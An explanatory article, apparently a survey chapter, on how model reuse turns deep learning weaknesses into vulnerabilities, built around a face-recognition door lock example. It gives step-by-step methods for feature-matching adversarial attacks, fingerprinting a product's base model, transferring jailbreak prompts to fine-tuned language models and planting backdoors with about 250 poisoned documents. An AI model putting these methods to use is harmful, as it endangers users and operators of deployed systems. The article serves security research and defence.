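# How model reuse and deployment turn deep learning weaknesses into exploitable vulnerabilities

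## How an ordinary weakness becomes an exploitable vulnerability

Deep learning is a way of making software by adjusting numbers instead of writing rules. Someone who wants a program to tell faces apart collects photographs labelled with names, and a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the program's answers mostly match the labels. The result is a neural network, or model, made of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. In a face model, the early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, the middle layers respond to larger features such as the line of a jaw, and the last layer turns those features into a name.

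Deep learning models have ordinary weaknesses. A small change to an image can change a model's output. A model learns coincidental patterns in its training data along with the ones the developer wanted, and individual training records can be recoverable from it. The file that stores its weights may also contain program code. These weaknesses usually harm no one. But many organisations no longer train models from scratch. They download a model, adapt it, shrink it and connect it to other software, and each step can change who can exploit a weakness and how much harm results.

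### One model, from photographs to a door lock

In a hypothetical case, a university laboratory gathers two million photographs of faces from public websites. The laboratory decides what to collect, but everyone who posts a photograph or writes its caption also influences the data. One person looking at one photograph per second would need 23 days without a break to see them all, so the laboratory removes duplicates and looks at a sample.

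The laboratory then trains the model, starting from random weights. This usually takes weeks to months, according to *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). The laboratory now has the data, the weights and the training records, and it tests the model on photographs that it kept out of training. The test covers only what those photographs contain, so it can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. In an example from *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019), an attacker adds pictures of a man called John wearing a special hat to the training data, and the model learns to treat the hat as a sign of John. It then identifies anyone wearing the hat as John. Testing it on photographs without the hat would not reveal the problem.

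The laboratory uploads the weights to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where anyone can download them. The hub's operators can see which account uploaded the file and can scan it for known malicious code, but they can't tell from the file how the laboratory chose its photographs. The model is now a base model, which other people adapt.

A firm that makes door locks downloads the model. The firm needs to recognise the 40 employees of one office, so it replaces the last layer with one that has 40 possible answers and continues training on a few hundred staff pictures. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the general practice of reusing what a model learned on one task for another is called transfer learning. The firm may update every weight, freeze most layers and train the rest, or train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, which it can share separately.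 The changes are often small. For example, a weight of 0.500 might become 0.503. The firm has every weight of this derived model and can test it as much as it likes, but it never saw the two million photographs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that defenders in this position typically know neither what a trigger looks like nor which training samples somebody tampered with.

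The firm then shrinks the model, because its 100 million weights at 32 bits each take up 400 megabytes, too much for the cheap chip in the lock. Quantization cuts the file to 100 megabytes by rounding each weight so that it fits in 8 bits. If the permitted values lie 0.01 apart, 0.503 becomes 0.50, which erases the change that fine-tuning made to that weight. Accuracy on ordinary pictures usually holds up, but Rezaei and Liu warn that a compressed model may behave completely differently from the original on unfamiliar or manipulated inputs. The firm can repeat its tests after rounding, so that they cover the version customers will run.

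Once the lock is installed on a door, the building manager has a camera, a bolt and a log of openings, and can check little beyond whether the right people get in. Li and colleagues group defenders by what they can inspect: all the weights, an adapter's weights, the probabilities behind an answer, or the answer alone. Defences that need less access are easier to deploy but can usually detect or repair less. The building manager, who has the most to lose from a wrong answer, can inspect only the answer.

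### Four things that the word "vulnerability" covers

A slightly altered photograph that fools a laboratory's model may reveal a weakness without establishing a vulnerability. The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that maintains public lists of software flaws, defines a weakness as a condition in a component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality (secrets get out), integrity (data or decisions go wrong) or availability (the service stops). Behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

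For a model, that definition leaves blanks to fill in: which attacker, with what access and effort, causing what harm. A weakness becomes an exploitable vulnerability when there are true answers to all of them. (NIST's *vulnerability* entry, from the US standards institute, is wider and also covers weaknesses that somebody triggers by accident.)

A possible risk falls short of a vulnerability. In the NIST definition reproduced by ND-ISAC, an information-sharing body for the American defence industry, risk combines how bad an event would be with how likely it is. Much of the literature on model security describes bad events whose likelihood cannot yet be estimated. Rezaei and Liu, for instance, describe a hypothetical attack on software that automatically picks a base model from records of past performance. The attacker publishes a backdoored model, then feeds the software falsified records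 so that it picks that model. Rezaei and Liu found no published work on the security of such software and left the attack's practicality open. Their scenario is worth studying, but it does not establish a vulnerability in any product.

A vulnerability can be exploitable without having been exploited. The clearest case is in Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric sign-in system. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-26644* records that inadequate handling of adversarial changes to the input let an unauthorised attacker pass as someone else. A general weakness of recognition models had become a vulnerability in a specific product, with a specific harm. But STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-26644* (2025) lists it as not exploited. The attack was highly complex and had to be carried out locally, working exploit code was unproven, and the estimated chance of exploitation within the next 30 days was 0.5%. Microsoft had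 already issued a fix.

### The same weights, a different verdict

These judgements depend mostly on access, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the office lock multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and opens when the sum passes a threshold. An intruder's picture falls short by 1. She limits her change to each pixel to 0.02, a fiftieth of its range, which is barely visible.

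If she knows the weights, she brightens every pixel that has a positive weight and darkens the others. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the total, and 10,000 of them add 2, which is enough to open the door. Her altered picture is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. If she has to guess, her changes mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02, a hundredth as much and too little to open the door. Real networks are more complicated than one sum, but anyone who has the weights can still calculate whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the output.

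An attacker who knows the model's weights has white-box access, and one who sees only its outputs has black-box access. Black-box access can still be enough for an attack. If the lock displayed its score, the attacker could change one pixel at a time and learn whether each change raises or lowers the score in about 10,000 tries. She could not do this if the lock only opened or stayed shut and blocked her after five failures. MITRE's catalogue entry for this weakness, *CWE-1039*, therefore lists less detailed outputs among its mitigations. The distinction between white-box and black-box access is less clear when a supposedly hidden model is derived from a public base model, because an attacker can download many of the layers it uses.

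The risk also depends on how the image reaches the model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, compared programs that read only from a built-in camera with programs that accept files or network traffic. They judged the camera safer, though not safe, since an attacker might tamper with the sensor or imitate its messages to a server. An attacker who can send files may not need an adversarial example. They also found flaws, 15 of which received catalogue numbers, in the software around three popular deep learning frameworks, and used one malformed image to gain remote control of a machine running a sample recognition program.

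An attacker can also intervene at an earlier stage. Li and colleagues distinguish attackers who can insert training data, those who can edit weights, those who can publish an adapter for others to download, and those who can only upload data to a company's fine-tuning service and observe the outputs. Describing an attacker's access as "white-box" or "black-box" is therefore incomplete without specifying the model and the stage.

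If the same face model only sorts holiday photographs, a successful attack puts a picture in the wrong album. The model still has the weakness, but the attack causes no security harm. In its catalogue entry for the weakness, MITRE notes that some consequences depend on how the application uses the algorithm.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that memorisation and susceptibility to adversarial inputs are statistical properties of models in general. In its view, a model that misreads a doctored picture is running as designed, much as a database is when a careless website passes it an attacker's query. The fault lies with the application that failed to control or check the input. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, a deliberately planted backdoor, because that defect can be traced to a particular weights file.

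The first part has considerable support. The CVE Board (2025), which oversees the catalogue, heard from its AI working group that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, a 2026 paper, likewise argues that declaring a vulnerability because a label flips is too model-centred, and calls for evidence that the attack defeats the purpose of the whole system. But NVIDIA's argument is mainly about where to file a defect and who should fix it, and the intruder can still get through the office door wherever the defect is filed. NVIDIA also asks whether an identifier would help users find and repair one specific model. With reuse, it would do so more often than it used to, because if 200 firms build on one defective file, they all need a shared identifier for it. The CVE Program already gives a single identifier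 to products that are vulnerable because they share the same code, but whether shared weights should be treated the same way is unsettled. The working group surveyed members on which AI cases merit an entry, and the CVE Board minutes describe the results as "surprisingly mixed". As of April 2026, MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* still called it difficult to tell common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses.

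### When a step amplifies a weakness

A pipeline step amplifies a weakness when, for the same attacker effort, it raises an attack's chance of success, its reach or the damage it does. Showing this requires comparing the same weakness, at the same level of effort, with and without the step. To show that fine-tuning amplifies a weakness, for example, researchers must measure how well an attack works on a comparable model trained from scratch as well as on the fine-tuned model.

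In a hypothetical example, an attacker plants a backdoor in one model. Without reuse, the model goes into one product, where the trigger works nine times in ten. With reuse, 200 firms fine-tune the model and the backdoor survives in three out of ten derived models, so the attacker can expect to succeed against 200 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 54 products instead of 0.9. Reuse multiplies the expected number of successes by 60, even though the chance of success against any single firm falls from 0.9 to 0.27. Fine-tuning is therefore a defence for each firm, but the success rate per firm doesn't measure how many products the attacker can compromise. The comparison also has to hold effort equal, so if planting a backdoor that survives fine-tuning takes ten times as much effort, the fair comparison is with ten ordinary attacks.

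Five different things may rise, and they call for different evidence:

- The attacker's knowledge rises when the weights, or most of them, are public.
- Persistence is the flaw's ability to outlast later changes to the model. It needs proof each time, since fine-tuning easily overwrites backdoors that come from poisoned data alone, as Li and colleagues note of early work.
- Concealment can come from surprisingly dull causes. Xiao and colleagues noticed that a framework and a desktop image viewer sometimes read the same file differently, so a person checking the training pictures might not see what the model sees.
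- Reach is the number of models, products or people that one flaw touches.
- Damage depends on what the output controls. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) gives the example of an ordinary software flaw that lets an attacker alter a model's input, with effects on the users and automated agents downstream.

A step can also make a weakness harder to exploit. Rezaei and Liu report a study in which adversarial examples transferred between compressed and uncompressed models, but heavier compression made the transfer slightly harder. MITRE lists compression as a mitigation. Quantization therefore amplifies only particular weaknesses, and only for particular attackers.

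Rezaei and Liu had already argued in 2019 that training methods create their own vulnerabilities, because each method rests on assumptions that an attacker can exploit. Besides transfer learning and compression, they examined federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on private data and send a server only their changes to the weights. The server never sees the data, so it cannot check the data for poison. In one experiment they cite, an attacker brought the shared model to 100% accuracy on a backdoor task in a single round. Defences against poisoning conflict with most privacy protections, because the defences need to examine each participant's changes and the protections hide or distort them. Rezaei and Liu found little or no security research on several other methods, so part of their overview listed suspected vulnerabilities, some of which later researchers have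 tested.

The table pairs five ordinary weaknesses with the steps that can amplify them.

| Ordinary weakness | Step that can amplify it | What may rise for the same effort |
|---|---|---|
| Small input changes alter the answer | Building on a public base model | Knowledge: the attacker can study much of the derived model in private |
| Training picks up rare associations | Collecting open data, then reusing the trained model | Persistence and reach: one planted association may pass into many derived models |
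| Models memorise some training records | Fine-tuning on private data from a base model that an attacker altered | Damage and concealment: more private information leaks, while the model seems to work normally |
| Model files can hold code | Sharing files through a hub | Reach and damage: the code may run on the computer of anyone who loads the file |
| Language models may follow instructions in untrusted text | Giving the model tools, such as email or file access | Damage: a bad sentence becomes a bad action |

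Each of these pairs is harmful only when both halves are present. MITRE uses the term "composite" for a related case, in which several weaknesses must be present at once and removing any one eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. The same logic gives downstream defenders some ways to reduce the risk without changing the model. The building manager cannot retrain or inspect the face model, but can add a card reader next to the camera so that a doctored photograph alone no longer opens the door.

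## What a fine-tuned model inherits from its public base model

The firm that makes the office lock keeps its fine-tuned weights private, but it replaced only one layer of a public base model, so an intruder can download almost all of the lock's model.

A derived model has an inherited weakness when public knowledge of its base model makes the derived model easier to fool. Unlike a backdoor, an inherited weakness involves no tampering with the base model. Even if the university laboratory that released the base model did everything right, an attacker could still learn a great deal from its public weights about the private models that other people build from them.

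Inherited weakness differs from the ordinary transfer of adversarial examples, in which an image altered to fool one model also fools a separately trained model because the two learned similar features. Ordinary transfer can be strong. In *Headless Horseman*, Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020) altered photographs to fool one image classifier, changing each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The same photographs reduced the accuracy of classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights to about 11% on a ten-class task, where guessing gives 10%.

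Those classifiers all had the same task and labels. A lock that recognizes 40 employees shares no labels with a base model trained on other people's faces, and ordinary transfer can then fail almost completely. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) made standard adversarial examples against the labels of public base models, and fewer than 0.3% fooled the models derived from those bases. They had much more success with an attack that uses only the base model's weights, not its labels.

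### Imitating a face inside the network

Suppose the firm froze the base model's first layers and trained only the layers after them. From an image x, the frozen layers compute a list of numbers T(x), called the image's features or internal representation. The lock's answer is S(x) = g(T(x)), where g is the part the firm trained. The intruder can calculate T(x) for any image on her own computer, but she knows nothing about g.

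She needs two photographs: x, of herself, and t, of an employee, perhaps from the company's website. She then searches for an altered version of her own picture, x′, that solves this problem:

minimise D(T(x′), T(t)), subject to d(x′, x) < P

Here D is the straight-line distance between two lists of features, and d measures how different the altered picture looks from the original. P is the perturbation budget, the most visible change she allows herself. She wants a picture that still looks like her to a person but from which the frozen layers compute features close to the employee's. Wang and colleagues measured visible change with a structural distortion score from 0 to 1, because using pixel-by-pixel distance often left marks on the faces that looked like tattoos. Each search took about two minutes on one graphics card and required no contact with the private model.

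If the search succeeded perfectly, T(x′) would equal T(t), and therefore

S(x′) = g(T(x′)) = g(T(t)) = S(t).

The lock would treat the intruder exactly as it treats the employee. This holds for every possible g, so it makes no difference how long the firm trained its own layers or on what data. Those layers receive only what the frozen layers pass on, and the frozen layers have passed on the same numbers for both pictures. (In some networks, shortcuts skip over several layers. The argument then applies to whole blocks of layers.)

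In practice the budget usually rules out a perfect match, so the attacker needs to know how much mismatch she can afford. The answer is short if g is a single linear layer. Let h be the features of a photograph of Alice, an employee, and let w·h + b be her lead over the runner-up, where w is the difference between the two names' weights. If the intruder's altered picture has features h′, her lead differs from Alice's by w·(h′ − h). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

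|w·(h′ − h)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖h′ − h‖.

The lead can change by at most the length of the weight vector times the mismatch. In a toy example with two features, w = (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1, and b = 0. Alice's photograph has features (5, 1), so her lead is 3.0 − 0.8 = 2.2. The intruder gets to (4.8, 1.1), a mismatch of √(0.04 + 0.01), or about 0.22. Alice's lead must still be at least 1.98. It is in fact 2.0, so the lock identifies the intruder as Alice. Any mismatch below 2.2 would have been small enough. With 40 names on the list, the same check applies to Alice's lead over each of the other 39.

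The bound extends to a firm that adjusts the early layers instead of freezing them. Suppose fine-tuning moves the features of any picture by at most r. A mismatch of m on the base model can then grow to at most m + 2r on the derived model, since the intruder's features and Alice's may both have moved. If r is 0.1, the toy mismatch is still at most 0.42 and the attack still works. If r is 1.5, the bound rises to 3.22 and the attack is no longer guaranteed to work, though it still might. The lock's protection depends on how far fine-tuning moves the features, and a firm can fine-tune every layer without moving them far.

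### How success depends on the amount of reuse

Wang and colleagues built four derived models, choosing for each task the kind of reuse that gave the best accuracy. They attacked each model with 1,000 randomly chosen pictures. A targeted attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker chose, and an untargeted attack if it gave any wrong answer.

| Task | Layers frozen | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
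|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising 65 faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Recognising 1,000 irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Recognising 43 traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Recognising 102 kinds of flower | None of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The random pairing made the targeted attack harder than it might be in practice. Many attempts had to pass an actor off as an actress or overcome a difference in lighting, whereas a real intruder could pick an employee who resembles her. The untargeted figure for irises is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly any noise changed that model's prediction.

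The drop from 92.6% to 1.1% can't all be attributed to fine-tuning, because the four models also differ in task, base model and perturbation budget. Comparing layers within each model gives better evidence. On traffic signs, the attack worked best when it matched features at layer 10, the last frozen layer. In later layers, the private model no longer computed what the public one did. In earlier layers, the features represent edges and lines, which are hard to imitate without visibly changing the image. On faces, the attack succeeded more than 88% of the time at layer 13 or deeper, but only 1.2% at layer 10.

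In one experiment, full fine-tuning gave almost no more protection than freezing layers. The team followed the tutorial for PyTorch, an open-source deep learning library, and trained two classifiers to tell ants from bees. The targeted attack fooled the one with frozen layers 88.0% of the time and the fully fine-tuned one 87.4% of the time. The tutorial's fine-tuning was short and gentle, so the weights had probably changed very little. With only two classes, any wrong answer is also the attacker's target, so the fair comparison is with the 37.25% for flowers rather than the 1.1%, though the gap is still large.

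Firms could retrain more of the model's layers, but that takes more data. With 90 pictures per person, the face model reached 98.55% accuracy when only its last layer was trainable and 75.85% when every layer was. With 50 pictures per person, unfreezing two more layers cut accuracy from 97.69% to 19.1%. The lock firm has only a few hundred pictures of 40 people, so retraining just the last layer is its most accurate option, even though it leaves the model most exposed to attack.

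The shortage of data also complicates the test for amplification, which requires a comparable model trained from scratch. When Wang and colleagues trained such a model on ten pictures of each person, it did little better than guessing, while the reused model reached 93.47% accuracy. There is little point in measuring how often an attack fools a model that doesn't work. A small firm that doesn't reuse a model may realistically have to go without one.

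### Working out which base model a product uses

The attacker has to know which base model to download. Firms often say which one they used, and there are not many candidates, since most developers start from a few popular models. Wang and colleagues point out that if a base model were private but its owner let customers build on it, the attacker could sign up as a customer.

If that fails, the attacker can test the product. When only the last layer of a derived model is new, its scores are W·T(x) + B, where T(x) is the features the base model computes from picture x, W is the new layer's weights, and B is a fixed list of biases, one per name. For each candidate base model, the attacker prepares a picture whose features under that model are all close to zero. If the product uses that base model, W·T(x) is close to zero and the product returns scores close to B, whereas a product built on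 a different model computes ordinary features and returns an ordinary answer.

The attacker can recognise B without knowing its values, because the biases are nearly equal. An ordinary photograph might give three employees probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, while a test picture made from the right base model gives something like 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. This unevenness was measured with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth and which ranges from 0 when all shares are equal to nearly 1 when one share takes everything. Across seven derived models, the coefficient was at most 0.058 when the test picture came from the right base model and at least 0.443 when it came from a wrong one. The test needed ten pictures per candidate base model, and it also distinguished two releases of the same Google model.

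This method works only if the product outputs its scores, which the office lock does not. It also fails on models with more retrained layers, such as the traffic sign and flower models, where the coefficient never fell below 0.839. A failed test suggests to an attacker that the product either has an unknown base or was retrained enough to be a poor target, so she can look for an easier one.

The team tested the whole sequence on models it built by following tutorials from three machine learning services. It identified the base model each time, and the attack then succeeded 96.5% of the time on Google's example, 99.4% on Microsoft's and 88.0% on PyTorch's. Microsoft's tutorial recommended full fine-tuning, so there the team switched to the option that freezes all but the last layer. For ethical reasons, it did not test customers' models. The results therefore show that people who followed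 common instructions in 2018 could end up with an exploitable model, but not how many did.

### Attacks that need less information

So far, the intruder has needed a photograph of an employee. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) describes an attack that works without one. The intruder doesn't know which people the system recognizes and doesn't mind which of them it mistakes her for.

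The experiments used VGG-Face, a public face recognition model that describes each picture with 4,096 features, with its last layer retrained to recognise between 5 and 20 people. The attack produces a picture in which one feature is very large and the rest are close to zero. It exploits softmax, the standard formula that turns scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score, so the ratio of two probabilities grows exponentially with the gap between their scores.

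A large feature value can turn a small difference in weights into near certainty. Suppose one feature has a weight of 0.02 for Alice and 0.01 for Bob, and everything else is zero. If the feature has an ordinary value of 20, the scores are 0.4 and 0.2, and the model gives Alice a probability of 55%. If the feature is 1,000, the scores are 20 and 10, which makes Alice about 22,000 times as likely as Bob and raises her probability to 99.995%.

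The model identified 87.82% of the crafted pictures as someone on the list with at least 99% confidence when the list had five people, and 79.16% when it had 20. Blocking a visitor after five failures would stop the pixel-by-pixel probing described earlier, but it would do little against an attack that usually works on the first attempt. An existing black-box attack reached 76.12% after about a million queries. The attack that used the public weights needed one query, plus 50,000 calculations on the attacker's own copy of the base model. This is close to the comparison needed to show amplification, and the advantage is large when queries are limited.

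The attack has a serious practical limit because the crafted picture need not resemble a face. It therefore suits a system that accepts image files with nobody watching better than a door with a guard. Rezaei and Liu also found a simple countermeasure. In ordinary face pictures, the largest feature value averaged about 24 and never exceeded 47.22, so a system could reject anything above 50, though it might also turn away some real faces. When they kept their crafted pictures under that limit, the success rate fell below 0.001%. A different kind of final layer, which checks whether the features resemble those seen in training, stopped every crafted picture but accepted 7.38% of random strangers.

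Abdelkader and colleagues considered an attacker who has an image that the private model will classify but doesn't know the model's classes, or even how many there are. The attacker alters the image to push the public base model's original classifier towards one of its less likely classes, hoping that the private model will misclassify the image too. The team tested this on a ten-class model in which only the last layer was new. (The paper calls the network ResNet50 in one sentence and ResNet18 in another.) The attack raised the model's error rate from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.38%, so about half of the increase came from the model's general fragility.

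That result seems to conflict with the 0.3% that Wang and colleagues got from attacking a base model's own labels, probably because the two attacks differed in strength. Wang and colleagues used a standard attack that looks for the smallest change that makes the base model answer wrongly, which leaves little margin when a different final layer has different decision boundaries. Abdelkader and colleagues kept optimizing for up to 80 steps within a fixed limit on the size of the change. An attack through the base model's labels can therefore work, but it is much less dependable than matching features.

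### Shared encoders and language models

Most of these experiments used image classifiers designed in the 2010s. Many newer products share an encoder, a large model that turns an image into features for other software to use. A search engine, a captioning tool and a robot that estimates distances may all use the same encoder, often without fine-tuning, so an attacker has more to gain from studying it.

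*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) tests attacks on two widely used families of encoder, CLIP and DINOv2. The attacks alter images to disturb the encoder's features and its attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each part of a picture gets, without using any information about the task. CLIP's accuracy at classifying 1,000 photographs fell to zero. For a captioning system built on an image encoder, a standard measure of similarity to human captions fell from 1.29 to 0.07. With DINOv2, errors in estimating depth roughly tripled, and the system almost completely lost its ability to outline objects.

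The same paper also shows how much the attack depends on the exact weights. On a test of matching photographs to captions, the attack made CLIP miss the right caption 99% of the time. Images made for one version of CLIP had success rates of only 2.4% to 6.4% against three other models, including a CLIP model with a different architecture.

Silva and colleagues only made the classifier's answers wrong, but *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose the answer too, using a method similar to the one from 2018. The attacker picks a "threat image", which serves the same purpose as the employee's photograph, and trains a separate network to alter any other picture so that the encoder gives both the same features. The private classifier then tends to give both the same label, whatever its labels are.

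The team then ran a more important test, fine-tuning the encoders together with the new classifiers. For six encoders, average targeted success was still between 84% and 100%. Lei and colleagues explain that a well-trained encoder changes little during fine-tuning, which is consistent with the ants and bees example. The attack also worked on CLIP, with averages from 89% to nearly 100%. However, the datasets consisted of small pictures in ten classes, and most of the encoders were small, so these percentages may not hold for a large commercial system with thousands of categories.

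Their results on ordinary transfer are less consistent than Silva's. Success ranged from 3.61% to 99.87% between encoders trained on the same data by different methods. An attacker with the wrong encoder may therefore succeed almost as often as one with the right encoder, or hardly ever.

An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, so against a language model she can instead look for an adversarial prompt, a wording that makes the model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked whether prompts found on a public model also work on private versions of it. They took eight open models with 7 to 13 billion weights and fine-tuned each for five purposes, including arithmetic and programming. The attacker could study the base model but could not query the private version while preparing the prompts.

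With the team's own method, prompts prepared on a base model worked on its fine-tuned versions between 62.6% and 89.0% of the time, depending on the base. The attacker in these tests could also practise on other models she had fine-tuned from the same base, which takes more effort. An older, better-known method succeeded 9.4% to 39.6% of the time using the base model, between a third and a little over half of its success rate with full access to the fine-tuned model. The base model's weights are therefore a partial substitute for the private ones, and their usefulness depends heavily on the attacker's skill.

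Prompts usually transferred best from a model's own base. The one exception was Qwen-7B, whose prompts worked better on a model derived from DeepSeek than on Qwen's own derivative. Many prompts from the wrong base also worked more than 60% of the time, so inheritance accounts for only part of the success. The advantage of the right base was durable. Its prompts succeeded 66% to 85% of the time when the firm had trained only an adapter, and 62% to 86% when it had rounded the weights to 8 bits. Further training on human preferences, a common way of teaching models to refuse, lowered the success rate only to between 54% and 76%. All eight base models date from 2023 and 2024, so these percentages may not hold for the much stronger open models of late 2026.

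### What it costs to break the link

Full fine-tuning may be a weaker defence than the 1.1% for flowers suggests. In *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied defect inheritance, which occurs when inputs that fool a base model also fool a model derived from it. They fine-tuned every weight of two standard image models on five datasets, and 73% of the malicious inputs still caused a wrong answer. This measure is easier for an attacker to meet than targeted success because it counts any mistake, though for many products any mistake is bad enough.

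They attribute this inheritance to small fine-tuning datasets, which do little to change weights that are irrelevant to the new task, so any flaws in those weights remain. Their tool, SeaM, searches for the weights that the new task needs and sets the others to zero before fine-tuning. It removed about half the weights and cut the inheritance rate to 16%, compared with 29% for an earlier tool built on the same idea. Average accuracy was about 82%, almost the same as with standard fine-tuning. The firm has to repeat the search for each new task, and the team tested only convolutional networks, an older design for images. The team also used the original base model to craft the malicious inputs, so they did not test against an attacker who prunes her own copy on similar data and uses that to craft the inputs.

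Another defence is to retrain the derived model so that its features differ from the base model's by at least a set amount. When Wang and colleagues did this to the face model, targeted success fell from 92.6% to 30.87%, while accuracy slipped from 98.55% to 95.69%. On the iris task, targeted success fell to 12.6% and accuracy improved. The test for identifying a model's base also failed on the retrained models. Training time rose from a few minutes to two hours, which most firms could accept. But untargeted attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time on both tasks. The defence would make it harder for an intruder to pass as a particular employee, but would do little to protect a system in which any wrong answer is a failure.

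Defences for shared encoders usually rely on adversarial training, which trains a model on altered images until it classifies them correctly. This usually makes the model perform worse on normal images. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports that an earlier defence, Gen-AF, raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered accuracy on normal images from 81.99% to 68.69%. A firm that faces few attacks might reasonably decide against such a defence.

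Their own defence, ZePAD, runs three encoders side by side and gives more weight to the more confident answers. Two are public encoders with adversarial training, and the firm trains the third on its own clean data. On one standard dataset, average accuracy under attack rose from 22.41% to 78.27%, and ordinary accuracy stayed at about 93%. The "zero sacrifice" in the title refers to accuracy; the firm must still run three encoders and train one of them itself. A firm that reused a public model because it had only a few hundred pictures would again be short of data. The attacks in these tests were untargeted, and in the main experiments the attacker had prepared the images against only one of the three encoders.

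Tan and colleagues found that existing defences did little to protect language models. A filter for unnatural text stopped none of their attack prompts, and the best of the other methods still let through about half or more on most models. They proposed that a firm secretly reorder the base model's internal units and rescale some of its weights before fine-tuning, in a way that leaves every output unchanged. This reduced the attack's success rate on four base models from 67.2–89.0% to 18.2–31.2%, with no noticeable loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

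It isn't clear why this works so well. A rearranged model that gives the same outputs as the original must also be vulnerable to the same prompts, so all the protection has to come from the fine-tuning that follows. Tan and colleagues attribute it to the changed internal representation, but it isn't clear why reordering units alone would change the result of fine-tuning. An independent replication would be useful before anyone relies on the defence. The defence also depends on secrecy. An attacker who guessed at the rearrangement ten times, using about 12 hours on a graphics processor for each guess, reached 29.9% on average with her best guess. Tan and colleagues concede that if the protected weights themselves leaked, she could approximate the secret and undo much of the protection.

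## Backdoors planted upstream that survive reuse

So far, the example has assumed that the university laboratory is honest, so the intruder has had to search its public model for pictures that happen to fool the lock. If someone planted a backdoor in that model before its release, she can instead open the lock by showing the camera the backdoor's trigger.

A planted behaviour is persistent if it still works after an honest user has adapted the model. One measure of persistence is the attack success rate after adaptation divided by the rate at release. A backdoor that worked 90% of the time at release and 27% after fine-tuning has a persistence of 30%. The measure can mislead on its own, because a backdoor that works only half the time has a persistence of 100% if adaptation leaves that rate unchanged.

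A firm can avoid a backdoor by using an untampered copy of the model, but that copy would still have any inherited weakness, since nobody planted it. An attacker plants a backdoor once, before the model is released, and anyone who knows the trigger can then use it against every derived model in which the backdoor survives. Exploiting an inherited weakness instead means preparing pictures for each target after the release.

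### Two ways in

A dishonest publisher controls the training data, the training procedure and the final weights. The publisher also writes the instructions that come with the model, including advice on which layers to freeze. Because the publisher is the last to change the model before users download it, the backdoor has to survive only what users do afterward.

An outsider can plant a backdoor without touching the weights, by putting text on web pages for a laboratory to collect as training data. The backdoor then has to survive the laboratory's later training as well as any changes made to the model downstream.

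Earlier studies assumed that an outsider had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If so, the attack would get harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

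The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, though those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight one. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the smaller share. The trigger phrase is also rare in clean text, so training on more clean text probably does little to remove the backdoor.

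The same pattern held for two other behaviours. In one test, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-weight model switch from English to German. In another, the team poisoned the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-weight model so that the trigger made it comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

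An outsider could plausibly get 250 documents into a training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one representative open training set. Growth in training data makes this weakness worse because the attacker still needs to write 250 documents but has more places to put them.

The gibberish trigger is less informative about how much damage an attacker could do. The team chose it because they could measure its effect in a raw model, before the further training that turns the model into an assistant. A backdoor that makes an assistant take a specific harmful action in a specific situation might need more poisoned documents. The team did not test one, or test whether any backdoor planted in the original training data survives that further training. In the language-switching test, continued training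 on clean data for at least 1,700 steps slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data.

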